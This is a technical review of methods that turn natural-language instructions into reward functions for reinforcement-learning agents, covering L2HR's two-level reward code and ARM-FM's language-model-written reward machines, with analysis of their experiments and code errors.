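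His example is a maze with two rooms. A robot in the left room has to reach a goal in the right room and loses 1 point per move. Its "exit" subtask ends at either of two doors. The robot loses 2 more points getting to the goal from the upper door and 6 more from the lower door. If the pseudo-reward is the same for both doors, the robot always leaves by the nearer one, even from cells where the upper door would make the whole trip shorter. Setting the pseudo-rewards to −2 and −6 fixes this, but the designer has to work out or guess those values.

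HRDL has the same problem, because each low-level policy trains without regard to what follows its option. The task reward isn't part of r_L either, so a long detour lowers the low-level policy's return only by whatever time penalty the pseudo-reward includes. The missing penalty adds an error in the high-level policy's choices. In a recursively optimal MAXQ policy, the parent at least chooses between its children by their actual returns. In the depot example, the high-level policy chooses an outcome worth 16 points over one worth 22, even if each low-level policy is the best possible for its option.

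Dietterich suggests defining a few versions of a subtask that differ only in their pseudo-rewards and letting the agent choose among them. The delivery robot could have one option for delivering food by the fastest route and another for delivering it while avoiding yellow cells. A rule about manner then becomes a choice of option, which d_H can reward directly. But someone has to define and train additional options for each new rule.

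### Older results on the limits of reward

Abel and colleagues studied what Markov rewards can express in general. They were testing an assumption behind much of reinforcement learning, that any goal can be turned into the maximisation of a sum of rewards. In their framework, a person can define a task in three ways:

- as a set of acceptable policies;
- as a partial ranking of policies;
- as a partial ranking of trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that an agent produces.

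They prove that each of these includes tasks that no Markov reward can capture.

One example is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state is only the agent's position, no reward can make the four acceptable policies better than all others. Another example has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes it optimal to take the same action in both states.

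The delivery robot has the same problem if the person asks it to alternate between food and medicine. Suppose it starts with two packs of each, and delivering one of each leaves it in the same state whichever comes first. Let p be the total flat reward for starting with food then medicine, and q the total for starting with medicine then food. Let u be the total for finishing with food then medicine, and v the total for finishing with medicine then food.

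| Order | Alternates? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Food, medicine, food, medicine | Yes | p + u |
| Medicine, food, medicine, food | Yes | q + v |
| Food, medicine, medicine, food | No | p + v |
| Medicine, food, food, medicine | No | q + u |

The total rewards for the two alternating orders add up to p + q + u + v, and so do those for the other two orders. A flat reward therefore cannot rank both alternating orders, which are the acceptable ones, above the other two. It can still make one alternating order the best by favouring food at the start, which is enough for a designer who needs only one obedient policy.

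A reward that also depends on the previous option avoids this obstacle, because the two openings end with different deliveries. If each move were an option, such a reward could also handle the grid example by adding a bonus for repeating the previous move. The obstacle remains when the relevant choice was made more than one option earlier.

Abel and colleagues also distinguish a strict standard for success, under which all acceptable policies must earn the same reward, from a looser one, under which they may earn different amounts as long as each earns more than every unacceptable policy. The looser standard makes more tasks expressible and suits behavioural specifications better, since obedient routes usually differ in length and so in task reward. The alternation example can't be expressed under either standard.

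For a finite environment with known transition probabilities, their algorithm either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, in polynomial time. For a set of acceptable policies, it compares each one with the policies that differ from it by a single action, and solves a linear program to find rewards that rank the acceptable ones higher. A designer who had the transition probabilities and a list of acceptable policies could use it to check whether a suitable reward exists before searching for one, but a natural-language instruction provides neither.

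The researchers also ran the algorithm on small random environments, most with four states and three actions, using 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly all settings, some sets were inexpressible, and the expressible share fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Inexpressible tasks therefore also occur outside specially constructed examples. But random sets of policies may have little in common with the instructions people give, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real instruction would be inexpressible.

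Their result about multiple environments is closer to the practical problem. A task may be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. The delivery robot's two loads are an example. One flat reward can leave both permitted orders open on Monday, and a different one can on Tuesday, but no single flat reward can on both days. This is a serious limitation of flat rewards, because a reward function written from a sentence would normally have to work for every map and load the robot encounters.

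Abel and colleagues proved their limits with counterexamples, and later work has made the boundaries more precise. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for three ways of specifying an order over policies. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. Five of them, including reward machines, rewards averaged over an unlimited future, and a logic for statements about time, can each express a task the other four cannot.

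It is therefore a modest achievement for HRD to be more expressive than a flat reward, and it doesn't place HRD above these alternatives. Two-level rewards and reward machines appear to have different strengths. A reward machine with enough states can count three food deliveries, and remembering a single option is not enough for that. But the machine changes state only on events that its labelling function reports. When the iTHOR agent sets out with empty hands, no event in the environment has yet shown whether it is fetching an egg or an apple. The machine can apply the stool rule on that part of the trip only if its designer includes the current option among the reported events.

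## L2HR: reward code for two levels and the agents trained on it

Qian and colleagues propose Language to Hierarchical Rewards (L2HR) to solve HRDL. A large language model writes d_H and d_L as separate Python functions, and reinforcement learning trains a policy on each. L2HR generates one batch of candidates for each level and discards those that crash or keep the agent from finishing its work. It has no evolutionary search like that of Ma and colleagues, because the fitness function is not available in HRDL until training is over.

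### The prompt

The prompt has five parts. For the high-level reward in Rescue World, they contain:

- **Task description:** The agent must deliver every object. The text gives the points per delivery and the cost per step, but not the code behind them.
- **Environment code:** Excerpts from the simulator show how it represents the state.
- **Options and actions:** A short text lists the options and explains that each takes several steps, and that the robot has to pick up an object before it can deliver it.
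- **Behavioural specification:** Here, this is the instruction about the order of deliveries.
- **Formatting rules and advice:** The function must not store anything between calls, define helper functions or use inputs that don't exist. It returns the reward and a breakdown of its components.

The environment code used some definitions from other files, so the researchers copied these into the prompt by hand. They also added a sample map, because the names in the code don't make clear what each number on the map stands for.

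The prompt also fixes the inputs of the function the model must write. These inputs match the definitions of the high-level, low-level and flat rewards, so only the high-level function receives the previous option.

Qian and colleagues use the flat function as a baseline. The same language model writes it from almost the same prompt, without the text about options, and its reward is used at both levels of the agent.

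The rule against storing anything between calls affects the flat baseline most. With a global variable, a flat function could record the last delivery and look it up at the next pick-up. The high-level function doesn't need this because the last delivery is one of its inputs.

### What people had already done to the instruction

HRDL defines the behavioural specification as a single string of text. In the experiments, however, people had already split each instruction into one passage about which subtasks to choose and another about how to carry them out. The high-level prompt contained only the first passage, and the low-level prompt only the second. L2HR does not split instructions itself, and the experiments don't test whether a language model could.

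The researchers had also reworded the instructions. In the overview diagram of the method, the robot is told to "group objects of the same type". The prompt for Rescue World is much more exact, telling the agent to pick up the same type of object as it last delivered if any are left, and otherwise the other type. The last delivery is the only piece of history that the high-level function receives. A person therefore did a large part of the reward design by turning "finish the food first" into a comparison between the next pick-up and the last delivery.

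For iTHOR, the researchers also told the language model that an option can take up to 30 steps, and that the bonus for alternating between apples and eggs should far outweigh the step costs but stay below the reward for a delivery. They did so because, when they wrote rewards for this task by hand, they found that whether the agent alternated depended heavily on the size of the bonus. In the published example, the model set the bonus at 8 points, compared with 10 for a delivery.

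The code excerpt for iTHOR also contained some of the researchers' own settings, including a 5-point bonus for alternating and a 1-point penalty for being within 1.5 metres of the stool. They appear to have used these values to grade the agents, since a perfect run switches type three times, which at 5 points each gives 15, the highest possible score for alternating.

The flat prompts included the same hints and the same code, so this help does not explain why two-level rewards did better. But the success rates depend partly on what the researchers had learned by tuning rewards themselves, which a person with a new task and a new instruction would not know.

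In Rescue World and iTHOR, the language model had to fit two rules into a single flat reward function, whereas L2HR gave it one rule at a time. Part of L2HR's advantage in those two tasks may come from giving the language model simpler functions to write.

### From candidate code to a trained agent

L2HR then goes through these steps:

1. GPT-4o writes eight low-level reward functions independently from the same prompt.
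2. A program rejects any function that doesn't compile or that uses variables outside those in the prompt.
3. Low-level policies train on the pseudo-reward plus each remaining d_L. L2HR keeps the policies whose total pseudo-reward is above a threshold, which means that they still complete their subtasks.
4. GPT-4o writes eight high-level reward functions, and the program checks them in the same way.
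5. L2HR pairs each high-level function with one of the surviving low-level policies. It uses a hash to make the match, so the pairing doesn't depend on quality.
6. A high-level policy trains on the task reward plus d_H, while the low-level policy stays fixed. L2HR returns every pair of rewards whose agent collects more than a threshold amount of task reward.

One pass takes at most 16 training runs, compared with 80 for a full Eureka search. Training still takes the most compute: in Rescue World, each low-level candidate needs two million simulated steps and each high-level candidate needs three million. Qian and colleagues found that at least one candidate in each batch passed the checks, so they left repeated revision to future work.

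These filters remove rewards that get in the way of the task, but none of them measures whether the agent follows the instruction. A reward function that always returned zero would compile, use only permitted variables and leave the agent free to complete every subtask and the whole task, so L2HR would return it. The method also returns all the surviving pairs without ranking them, so someone still has to watch the agents and choose.

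### Three simulated tasks

Rescue World is the familiar delivery task, with the ordering rule at the high level and the danger-zone rule at the low level. Its state is a list of 407 numbers.

In the iTHOR household, the agent has to carry two apples and two eggs to the sink, moving in steps of 25 centimetres and turning by 90 degrees. As in Rescue World, the task has eight subtasks, but each can last about 30 steps. The high-level rule is to alternate between apples and eggs, and the low-level rule is to keep away from the stool on trips for eggs.

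Kitchen is a one-player version of Overcooked, a cooking game that researchers use to study how people and AI systems work together. The agent makes a salad in five subtasks: chopping a tomato, chopping an onion, chopping a lettuce, combining them and putting the salad on a plate. The only rule is that the agent should chop the tomato first, then the onion, then the lettuce.

Unlike the other two tasks, Kitchen comes with fixed programs that carry out each option, so there is no low-level policy to train and no low-level reward to write. The task reward arrives only at the end, which makes learning hard, so the researchers gave the high-level policy recorded demonstrations to start from. These demonstrations showed how to make the salad and did not depend on the instruction about order.

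### Reading the generated code

In the published examples, the two-level functions are short and close to the wording of the instruction. The high-level function for Rescue World compares the type of pack the previous option delivered with the type the new option would fetch, and adds 5 points if they match and packs of that type remain. An agent that delivers food, food, medicine, medicine earns 10 bonus points. One that delivers food, medicine, medicine, food earns 5, and one that alternates earns no bonus.

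The low-level function subtracts 5 points for every step the robot stands in a yellow cell while a "deliver" option is running. In a comment, GPT-4o labelled this amount as user-defined, although the instruction contained no number.

The flat function for the same task also has to compare the next pack with the last one delivered. It has no input with this information, so it contains the line

`recently_delivered = -1`

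and a comment saying that the value is to be inferred from context. The function then adds 1 point for picking up an object whose type equals this value. No object has type −1, so the agent can never earn the bonus. The code is valid Python, uses no forbidden variable and does nothing to stop the agent from finishing, and half of the instruction has no effect.

The rest of the flat function is sound. It computes which cell the robot is about to enter and subtracts 1 point if that cell is yellow and the robot is holding something. The state contains all the information required for this calculation.

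For iTHOR, the low-level function subtracts 2 points when the agent is within 1.5 metres of the stool and the current option is to pick up or put down an egg. The flat function can't check the option, so it checks whether any egg is still on the table or in the agent's hand. As a result, the penalty also applies on trips for apples until both eggs are in the sink.

The alternation part of the flat function has a worse fault. If there is an apple in the sink, it treats the last delivery as an apple, even when the agent has delivered an egg since. It then adds 5 points whenever the agent tries to pick up or put down any object while objects of the other type remain on the table, whether or not the attempt succeeds. As written, an agent would earn 5 points for each of many useless attempts, while a completed delivery earns 10.

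The flat function for Kitchen contains a different kind of error. The prompt gives each move as a pair of numbers with the horizontal change first, so "up" is (0, −1). The function reads the first number as the vertical change, so when the agent uses a chopping board above it, the function checks the cell to the agent's left. The high-level function needs no coordinates. It adds 0.5 points if the previous option was "chop tomato" and the new one is "chop onion", adds the same for "chop onion" followed by "chop lettuce", and subtracts 1 point for chopping something that is already chopped.

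A flat reward function could also have avoided using coordinates in Kitchen. The state records which chopped ingredients exist, so the function could apply a small penalty on every step when there is a chopped onion but no chopped tomato, at least until mixing starts. GPT-4o instead wrote code meant to detect the act of chopping, which is closer to the instruction's wording but harder to implement.

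### Code errors and unfinished tasks

Qian and colleagues generated eight candidate functions three times for each method and task, giving 24 per combination. Flat functions had clearly higher code error rates than two-level functions in all three tasks. In Rescue World, GPT-4o often invented a variable, such as `last_delivered_type`. In iTHOR, its code tried to read internal simulator variables that the prompt had not made available. In Kitchen, where no needed variable was missing, the errors came from handling coordinates, such as treating a single number as a list.

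Among the candidates that ran, two-level rewards were more likely than flat ones to produce an agent that could finish the task. Some flat functions for Rescue World used the robot's position as a rough guide to the type of the last delivery. In iTHOR, one action picks up the nearest object. The flat functions looked up where each object was stored in the state instead of measuring distances, so they often rewarded the wrong pick-up. The completion rate there was notably low.

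When a candidate reward function crashes, the user loses that candidate and a fraction of a second. If the function runs but rewards the wrong thing, the filter rejects it only after a full training run. If it merely leaves out part of the instruction, the filter doesn't catch it.

### How well the agents followed the instructions

The researchers wrote their own reward for each rule to grade the agents, and counted an agent as expert-level if it earned the highest possible score on every rule. They also trained agents on rewards they wrote by hand to find out what each form of reward could achieve without a language model.

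| Reward used in training | Rescue World | iTHOR | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flat, by GPT-4o | 12.50% | 0% | 10% |
| Two-level, by GPT-4o (L2HR) | 69.23% | 62.50% | 92.86% |
| Flat, by hand | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Two-level, by hand | 80% | 100% | 100% |

L2HR did far better than the flat rewards from the same language model in all three tasks. It also came close to the researchers' hand-written two-level rewards in Rescue World and Kitchen. The gap was largest in iTHOR.

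The 80% for hand-written rewards in Rescue World suggests that an agent trained on a correct reward can still break its instructions. All of those agents followed the ordering rule, but their average penalty for danger zones was 1.00 with a standard deviation of 2.24, which is what five runs would give if one agent lost 5 points and the other four lost none. Some of L2HR's shortfall in this task may therefore come from the training rather than the generated code.

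The average scores for each rule show where the flat rewards fell short:

| Rule | Best possible score | Task reward only | Flat, by GPT-4o | L2HR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World: one type at a time | 20 | 11.22 | 9.38 | 16.65 |
| Rescue World: avoid danger zones | 0 | −16.46 | −2.62 | −0.69 |
| iTHOR: alternate types | 15 | 4.10 | 7.67 | 14.19 |
| iTHOR: avoid the stool for eggs | 0 | −23.38 | −35.20 | −3.75 |
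| Kitchen: chopping order | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.39 |

The two methods performed similarly on the danger-zone rule, which depends only on what the robot is holding. This indicates that L2HR has no general advantage in Rescue World that would raise every score. Its advantage there is on the rule that requires memory.

On the stool rule, the agents with flat rewards did worse than agents given no instruction. Qian and colleagues explain that the generated functions applied the penalty only on the step when the agent picked up or put down an egg, so the agent had no reason to avoid the stool on the way. The flat function they published instead applies the penalty too widely, so GPT-4o evidently got this rule wrong in more than one way.

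The scores also allow an estimate of how many extra steps the agents took to follow the instructions. The reported total is the sum of the task reward and the scores for the rules, so subtracting the rule scores leaves the task reward. In Rescue World, the task reward was about 79 points for agents trained on it alone and 78 for L2HR, a difference of one step in a run of about 41. In Kitchen, L2HR's agents needed about six extra steps on top of 25. In iTHOR, their task reward was more than 4 points lower, which at 0.1 points per step is over 40 extra steps on top of about 84, lengthening the task by about half.

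### How many candidates the percentages represent

The percentages come from small numbers of agents. In Rescue World, 69.23% is 9 out of 13, and in Kitchen, 92.86% is 13 out of 14. The 10% for flat rewards in Kitchen is one candidate out of ten. The 62.50% for L2HR in iTHOR is probably 5 out of 8, so one agent more or less would change it by 12.5 percentage points. The differences between the methods are large enough to hold despite the small samples, but the differences between tasks may not be.

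The figures also leave out every candidate whose agent failed to finish the task. This is reasonable for L2HR, since the method discards such candidates, but it hides how much of the generated code was useful. Of the 24 high-level functions for Rescue World, 9 (38%) led to an agent that followed both rules. In Kitchen, 13 of 24 (54%) did, compared with 1 of 24 for the flat functions. Leaving out the failures makes both methods look better, but it helps the flat rewards more in relative terms because more of them failed.

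A user of L2HR would receive the 13 surviving agents in Rescue World without knowing which 9 are obedient. Watching 13 recordings is not much work for a task of 40 steps, but it would be a serious burden for a task that takes hours. A rule that applies only in rare situations also might not come up in the recordings.

### A baseline without memory

In Rescue World and iTHOR, Qian and colleagues asked for flat functions that depend on the previous delivery but provided no input that contains it, which partly explains the poor results. A fairer baseline would be a single function whose inputs include the previous option, the current option and the action. They didn't compare L2HR with this baseline, which would have shown whether writing two separate functions helps beyond providing the additional inputs.

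Even without additional inputs, a flat reward could have scored above 0% in both tasks. The grading counted only whether each run obeyed the rules, so the stricter food-first reward would have been enough for the ordering rule in Rescue World.

A similar trick works for alternating between apples and eggs in iTHOR, where the agent starts with two of each. The function could subtract points for holding an egg when the sink contains equal numbers of apples and eggs, and for holding an apple when it contains more apples. The agent would then deliver an apple, an egg, an apple and an egg, in that order. The state includes all the information this function uses.

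The hand-written flat rewards did not use such tricks, so flat rewards could score higher than the zeros in their row. The zeros do show how easily a designer can miss the workaround.

### Why Kitchen is the fairest comparison

In Kitchen, hand-written flat and two-level rewards performed equally, with perfect chopping order in every run and an average total of 1.10. The state records which ingredients have been chopped. This is enough to enforce the order, so neither method was missing an input. There was also only one rule, so L2HR gained nothing from receiving the rules separately. The remaining difference is how hard it was for GPT-4o to write correct code in each form.

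Among the candidates whose agents finished the salad, 13 of 14 two-level rewards produced the right order, compared with 1 of 10 flat ones. Even with so few candidates, a gap this large is unlikely to be luck. It also can't be due to agents chopping in the right order by accident, because that order takes extra steps and no agent trained on the task reward alone followed it.

This is the best evidence in the experiments that option names help a language model write correct rewards. "Chop onion" is both a phrase in the instruction and a value that the function can compare directly. The flat function has to detect the same event from grid positions, and the published example swaps the axes.

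The result may be due more to vocabulary than to hierarchy. A flat reward function with an input for "the agent has just chopped an onion" might have been just as easy to write. If so, the benefit would come from describing the environment in the terms that people use. A hierarchical agent provides such terms without extra work, but only if someone has already defined options at the right level. In Kitchen, the options came from an earlier system whose designers had chosen "chop onion" as a unit.

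The fixed controllers and the demonstrations limit the result further. Because the controllers are fixed, only the high-level stage of L2HR remains, and no designed reward could spoil the way an option is carried out. Kitchen is therefore a fair test of writing a high-level reward, but it does not test the low-level half of the method. The demonstrations also showed the agents a way to make a salad, which they would otherwise have had to discover from a reward that comes only at the end.

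### Ratings from people

The automatic grades rely on the researchers' own translation of each rule into code, so Qian and colleagues checked the grades by asking people to watch the agents. They recruited 40 participants in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and excluded ten who failed questions about the rules. They split the remaining 30 evenly between Rescue World and Kitchen.

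Each participant read the rules and then watched videos of agents, three per method for Rescue World and two per method for Kitchen. They did not know which method had produced which agent. After each video they answered a question about what had happened and rated from 1 to 5 how well the behaviour matched the rules. The researchers dropped a rating if the answer about that video was wrong.

| Rule | Average rating, flat | Average rating, L2HR | Agents with a perfect rating from everyone, flat | Agents with a perfect rating from everyone, L2HR |
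|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World: one type at a time | 2.42 | 4.76 | 12.50% | 76.92% |
| Rescue World: avoid danger zones | Similar | Similar | 50.00% | 61.54% |
| Rescue World: overall | 3.46 | 4.64 | 12.50% | 53.85% |
| Kitchen: chopping order | 1.70 | 4.47 | 10.00% | 71.43% |

The ratings match the automatic grades on every main point. People saw a large difference in the order of deliveries, little difference in the danger zones and the largest difference in Kitchen. This makes it unlikely that L2HR did well only by matching some peculiarity of the grading code.

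Human ratings were somewhat harsher than the automatic scores. In Kitchen, 13 of the 14 agents earned the maximum automatic score, but only ten received a perfect rating from everyone who saw them. In Rescue World, nine of the 13 agents earned the maximum score and seven received a perfect rating from every viewer. One dissatisfied viewer is enough to lose an agent its perfect rating, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the grading code missed anything.

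The researchers showed participants only agents that had completed the task. In some Kitchen batches, just two of the eight flat candidates had done so, so participants saw fewer videos for Kitchen. The ratings therefore compare only successful agents and don't measure how often each method produces one.

The statistical tests have a similar limit. For the chopping order, the difference was significant at p < 0.001. Because the test treats each participant as one observation, it shows that another group of viewers would probably rate these agents the same way, but not that a new batch of reward functions would be equally good. Showing that would require more than three batches.

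The researchers also wrote the instructions themselves, divided them by level and tested them before the participants judged agents against them. The study supports the claim that non-experts can recognise the behaviour L2HR produces, but it didn't test whether they could get that behaviour by writing their own instructions.

### What remains untested

The three tasks contain five rules. Each rule about order depends on the most recent subtask and nothing earlier, and each rule about manner depends on the state and the current subtask. These are the inputs of the two reward functions. No test included a rule that needs a longer memory, such as a limit on consecutive deliveries of one type, or a rule that is hard to assign to one level, such as "Be quick, but don't rush when you are near people", which could affect both the choice of subtasks and the way the agent moves. The results show that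 L2HR works well on instructions that fit its form, but it is unclear how many real instructions do.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote all the reward code. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes with coordinates, which would narrow the gap in Kitchen. It might also write code that infers the order of delivery in Rescue World from the remaining packs. But no model could write a flat function that recovers the last delivery when the state contains no trace of it, so that part of the advantage should remain.

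The experiments ran entirely in simulation, with options, pseudo-rewards and exact state variables supplied in advance. On a physical robot, the distance to a stool or the contents of a hand would be estimates from a camera, so a correctly coded reward function could still receive wrong inputs. Qian and colleagues name robots as an important next step, along with evolutionary search, human feedback and ways to discover options automatically.

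L2HR's code is public, but as of October 2026 there appears to be no independent replication or direct follow-up. The nearest later work is *Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026), which also has a language model formulate rewards for a hierarchical agent and uses a two-stage prompt to make them more reliable. It is meant to help agents learn long tasks with rare or delayed rewards, so it doesn't test whether L2HR's results on behavioural instructions hold up.

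## ARM-FM: instructions turned into an automaton that pays rewards

The high-level reward in HRDL depends on only one previous option, so it cannot express a rule about the last three deliveries. A reward machine, an automaton that gives rewards according to its state, can track more of the history. Experts have mostly built these machines by hand, one task at a time. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write them from a description of the task.

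### States, events and the labelling function

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, start from a set of events that a program can detect in the environment, such as "the robot has just delivered food". A reward machine then consists of:

- a finite set of states, including a starting state u₀;
- a set of terminal states, which may be empty;
- a transition function δ_u, which gives the next machine state for each machine state and set of events;
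- a reward function δ_r, which in the simple version gives a number for each machine state and set of events.

A *labelling function* L connects the machine to the environment. It takes one step of the environment, from state s through action a to state s′, and returns the events that are true of that step. The machine then updates:

σ = L(s, a, s′)

r = δ_r(u, σ)

u′ = δ_u(u, σ)

In the general version, δ_r gives each machine state a complete flat reward function, so the rules for rewarding the agent can differ between stages.

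The policy receives both the environment state s and the machine state u, instead of s alone, which makes the reward Markov again. The machine state serves as the agent's memory, because two histories that end in the same environment state can end in different machine states.

In one of their examples, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on the decorations. The machine changes state when the robot picks up the coffee and gives a reward of 1 when the robot then reaches the office. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode with no reward, so even this early example contains a rule about how to do the task.

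### Two machines built by hand

For the rule "finish one supply type before starting the other", the delivery robot needs a three-state machine. The labelling function must report each delivery and whether packs of each type are still waiting.

| Machine state | When the robot delivers food | When the robot delivers medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Go to "food last" | Go to "medicine last" |
| Food last | Stay | Go to "medicine last"; −5 if food is still waiting |
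| Medicine last | Go to "food last"; −5 if medicine is still waiting | Stay |

With two packs of each type, the two delivery orders that obey the instruction lose no points. The order food, medicine, medicine, food loses 5 points because the robot leaves food waiting once. The order food, medicine, food, medicine loses 10. The machine also works for loads of any size and for packs that arrive late. Its three states match the three possible last options that the HRDL reward tracks when the robot chooses its next pack: "deliver food", "deliver medicine" and the dummy.

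The number of states depends on which events the labelling function reports. If it doesn't report on waiting packs, the machine has to count deliveries. For n packs of each type, it needs a starting state, n − 1 states for an unfinished run of food, n − 1 for an unfinished run of medicine, and one for everything after that, or 2n in total. That is four states for two packs of each type and 20 for ten, and each machine is correct for only one value of n.

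The rule "never three food deliveries in a row", which needs more memory than the HRDL reward has, also needs only three states, which count consecutive food deliveries from zero to two. A food delivery moves the machine up one state, and a medicine delivery returns it to zero. In the last state, another food delivery brings a penalty of 5 points and leaves the machine where it is.

A designer can enforce both rules by running the machines side by side. This gives up to 3 × 3 = 9 combined states, though only four can occur, because a run of food deliveries implies that food came last. But if there are three food packs and some medicine, the rules contradict each other, and every possible sequence of deliveries loses at least 5 points. The combined machine still runs normally, so someone has to notice the conflict.

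A finite machine cannot count without limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that it can distinguish histories only by patterns that regular expressions can describe. "Keep the numbers of food and medicine deliveries within one of each other" needs only a few states, since the machine can stop counting once the robot breaks the rule. "Give a reward at the end if the numbers are equal" needs a state for every possible difference, so a finite machine can express it only if the number of deliveries has a known maximum.

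### Learning with a visible reward

A reward machine gives the learning algorithm access to the structure of the reward, which ordinary reward code does not. *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) describes three algorithms that Toro Icarte's group developed for this setting. The baseline runs ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, on the pairs (s, u).

Another algorithm reuses each real step for every machine state. Suppose the robot delivers medicine while food is waiting. It loses 5 points for this in the "food last" state and none in the other two, and the algorithm can work out all three outcomes from one delivery.

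The third algorithm, which is hierarchical, treats each move between machine states as an option and learns a separate value function for each option. For the ordering machine, the options would include delivering food and delivering medicine. A machine can therefore supply a hierarchical agent with subtasks, which HRDL requires someone to define in advance.

### How ARM-FM writes a machine

ARM-FM uses a language model at four points:

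1. A generator model reads a description of the environment and the mission, with a picture, and writes the machine's states, transitions and rewards as plain text. The prompt asks for as few states as possible and for rewards that guide the agent towards the goal.
2. A critic model checks the logic and looks for missing events and rewards that the agent could exploit. It approves the machine or lists changes for the generator to make. A person can replace the critic in any round.
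3. A model writes the labelling function as short Python functions, one per event, that read the environment's internal state. A critic checks this code as well.
4. A model writes an instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key", and an embedding model turns the instruction into a vector.

The agent learns from the sum of the environment's reward and the machine's reward. Its policy receives the environment state and the vector for the current machine state. Unlike state numbers, these vectors reflect how similar the tasks are. "Pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" have similar vectors, so the agent can apply what it learned from one to the other.

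The agent has only one policy. The machine state serves as a subtask, but no high-level policy chooses it, because events in the environment determine every transition.

### Reading the generated machines

The machine for DoorKey, a small grid task, has four states. It gives a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.3 for opening the door and 1 for reaching the goal. Losing the key before the door is open gives a reward of -0.2, which cancels the reward for picking it up.

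The machine that Creus Castanver and colleagues print for the Meta-World robot arm contains a loop with a positive total reward, although they say that none of their machines does. The arm earns 0.2 for approaching an object and 0.4 for grasping it, and loses 0.4 for letting go, which returns the machine to its starting state. Each round of approaching, grasping and dropping therefore earns 0.2 points, and eight rounds earn more than the 1.5 points for success. This version had already passed the critic's check, and a person had rescaled its rewards.

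Two other printed machines have errors:

- In UnlockToUnlock, where the agent opens two doors and picks up a ball, the code for "entered the goal room" tests whether the agent is in the leftmost five columns. A comment calls this an "example check". The machine reaches its last state when the test is true, so it will normally never pay the 1 point set aside for the ball.
- In the machine for Craftium, a game like Minecraft, the rewards for stone, iron and diamonds belong to transitions that don't exist. As printed, the machine pays only for wood, although the reported training results suggest that the machine in use paid for more.

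These faults resemble those in L2HR's flat reward code, where valid Python rewarded the wrong thing. They are easier to find in an automaton, because a person can add up the rewards around a loop of three states, and a short program could do it for every loop. Creus Castanver and colleagues suggest using formal verification to reduce the need for human checking.

### Tests in four environments

GPT-4o wrote the machines for the first three environments below, and open models wrote those for XLand-MiniGrid. The results are averages over three training runs with different random seeds.

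| Environment | Task | Result with ARM-FM | Human correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | Find keys, open doors and reach a target | Near-perfect reward on three hard tasks where the baselines made no progress | A missing transition in one task; advice to add intermediate rewards in another |
| Craftium | Gather wood, stone and iron, then mine a diamond | Completed the sequence consistently; the baseline made minimal progress | None |
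| Meta-World | Five robot-arm tasks, such as putting an object on a shelf | More successes than with a success-only reward in most tasks | A person rescaled the rewards |
| XLand-MiniGrid | One to ten grid tasks learned together | High success with ten tasks; the baseline failed as tasks were added | None |

The MiniGrid baselines were an agent with only the environment's reward, the same agent with a curiosity bonus, and a language model that chose actions directly. A reward from an image model that scored how well the scene matched a description of the goal also failed.

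In XLand-MiniGrid, the researchers tested the two parts of the method separately. When agents had only the text vectors, their performance fell quickly as the number of tasks grew. Agents with only the machine's rewards learned several tasks but struggled because their policies had no input that identified the current subgoal. Agents with both did best. One of them solved a new task without further training, using a new machine that combined subgoals the agent had already practised.

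These are good results for tasks with rare rewards, but every comparison is with an agent that had no reward, or a poor one, for the intermediate steps. ARM-FM is not compared with Eureka, Text2Reward or any other system that writes ordinary reward code. In DoorKey, the current state shows whether the agent has the key and whether the door is open, so a flat reward function could reward the same steps. The experiments show that a generated machine is much better than a reward only for success, but not that the automaton is better than ordinary reward code.

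### A thousand machines and one judge

Creus Castanver and colleagues tested which models can write correct machines by having open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families write the machine, labelling code and state instructions for each of 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks. Larger models were fully correct more often, with Qwen3-32B among the best. Mistral-Small was better at writing valid machines than correct labelling code, which suggests these are partly separate skills.

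Another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, graded the 1,000 machines for correctness, and no person corrected any of them. It belongs to the same family as one of the strongest models it graded, so it may share that model's mistakes. The critic in the main experiments was also a language model, and it failed to catch the Meta-World loop. The ranking by size is plausible, but the share of machines that would train an agent properly is less certain. The agents in the multi-task experiment trained on at most ten of these tasks.

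### What a test of manner would need

All of these tests measure whether the agent completes a task. The Craftium machine specifies an order, but the game requires that order too, because the agent has to gather wood, stone and iron before it can mine a diamond. Likewise, an agent in DoorKey needs the key before it can open the door. In both environments, any agent that succeeds must have followed the sequence.

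Testing whether ARM-FM can make an agent follow instructions about how to do a task requires a task that can be finished in several ways, such as Rescue World, and an instruction that allows only some of them. Researchers would keep the points for deliveries fixed, use ARM-FM to generate an automaton from the instruction, and score the agent's obedience with separate code. They would also need a flat reward from the same language model, to find out what the automaton adds, and a rule such as "never three food deliveries in a row", which L2HR's memory is too short to track.

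ARM-FM's prompts would also have to change. They call for rewards that mark progress towards the goal, and crossing a yellow cell while carrying a pack may well be progress. The paper's theoretical guarantee is that the machine leaves the best policies for the original task unchanged. This concerns completing the task and doesn't help enforce how the agent completes it.

### Detecting events without hand-written code

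ARM-FM's labelling functions read the simulator's internal state, which a robot with a camera doesn't have. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), Li, Klassen and colleagues train a neural network to detect events, using recorded trajectories labelled with which events were true at each moment. The system also learns to estimate how close the agent is to making each event true or false, and combines these estimates into a progress reward for any machine built from the same events.

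In a simulated scene with drawers and boxes, 350 labelled trajectories were enough for the agent to learn to pick up a red, a blue and a green box in that order, although none of the trajectories involved more than one box. The agent succeeded in every test with the progress reward and never without it. In a grid world called GeoGrid, agents reached a red, a blue and a green object in turn while avoiding all triangles, and earned the highest possible score.

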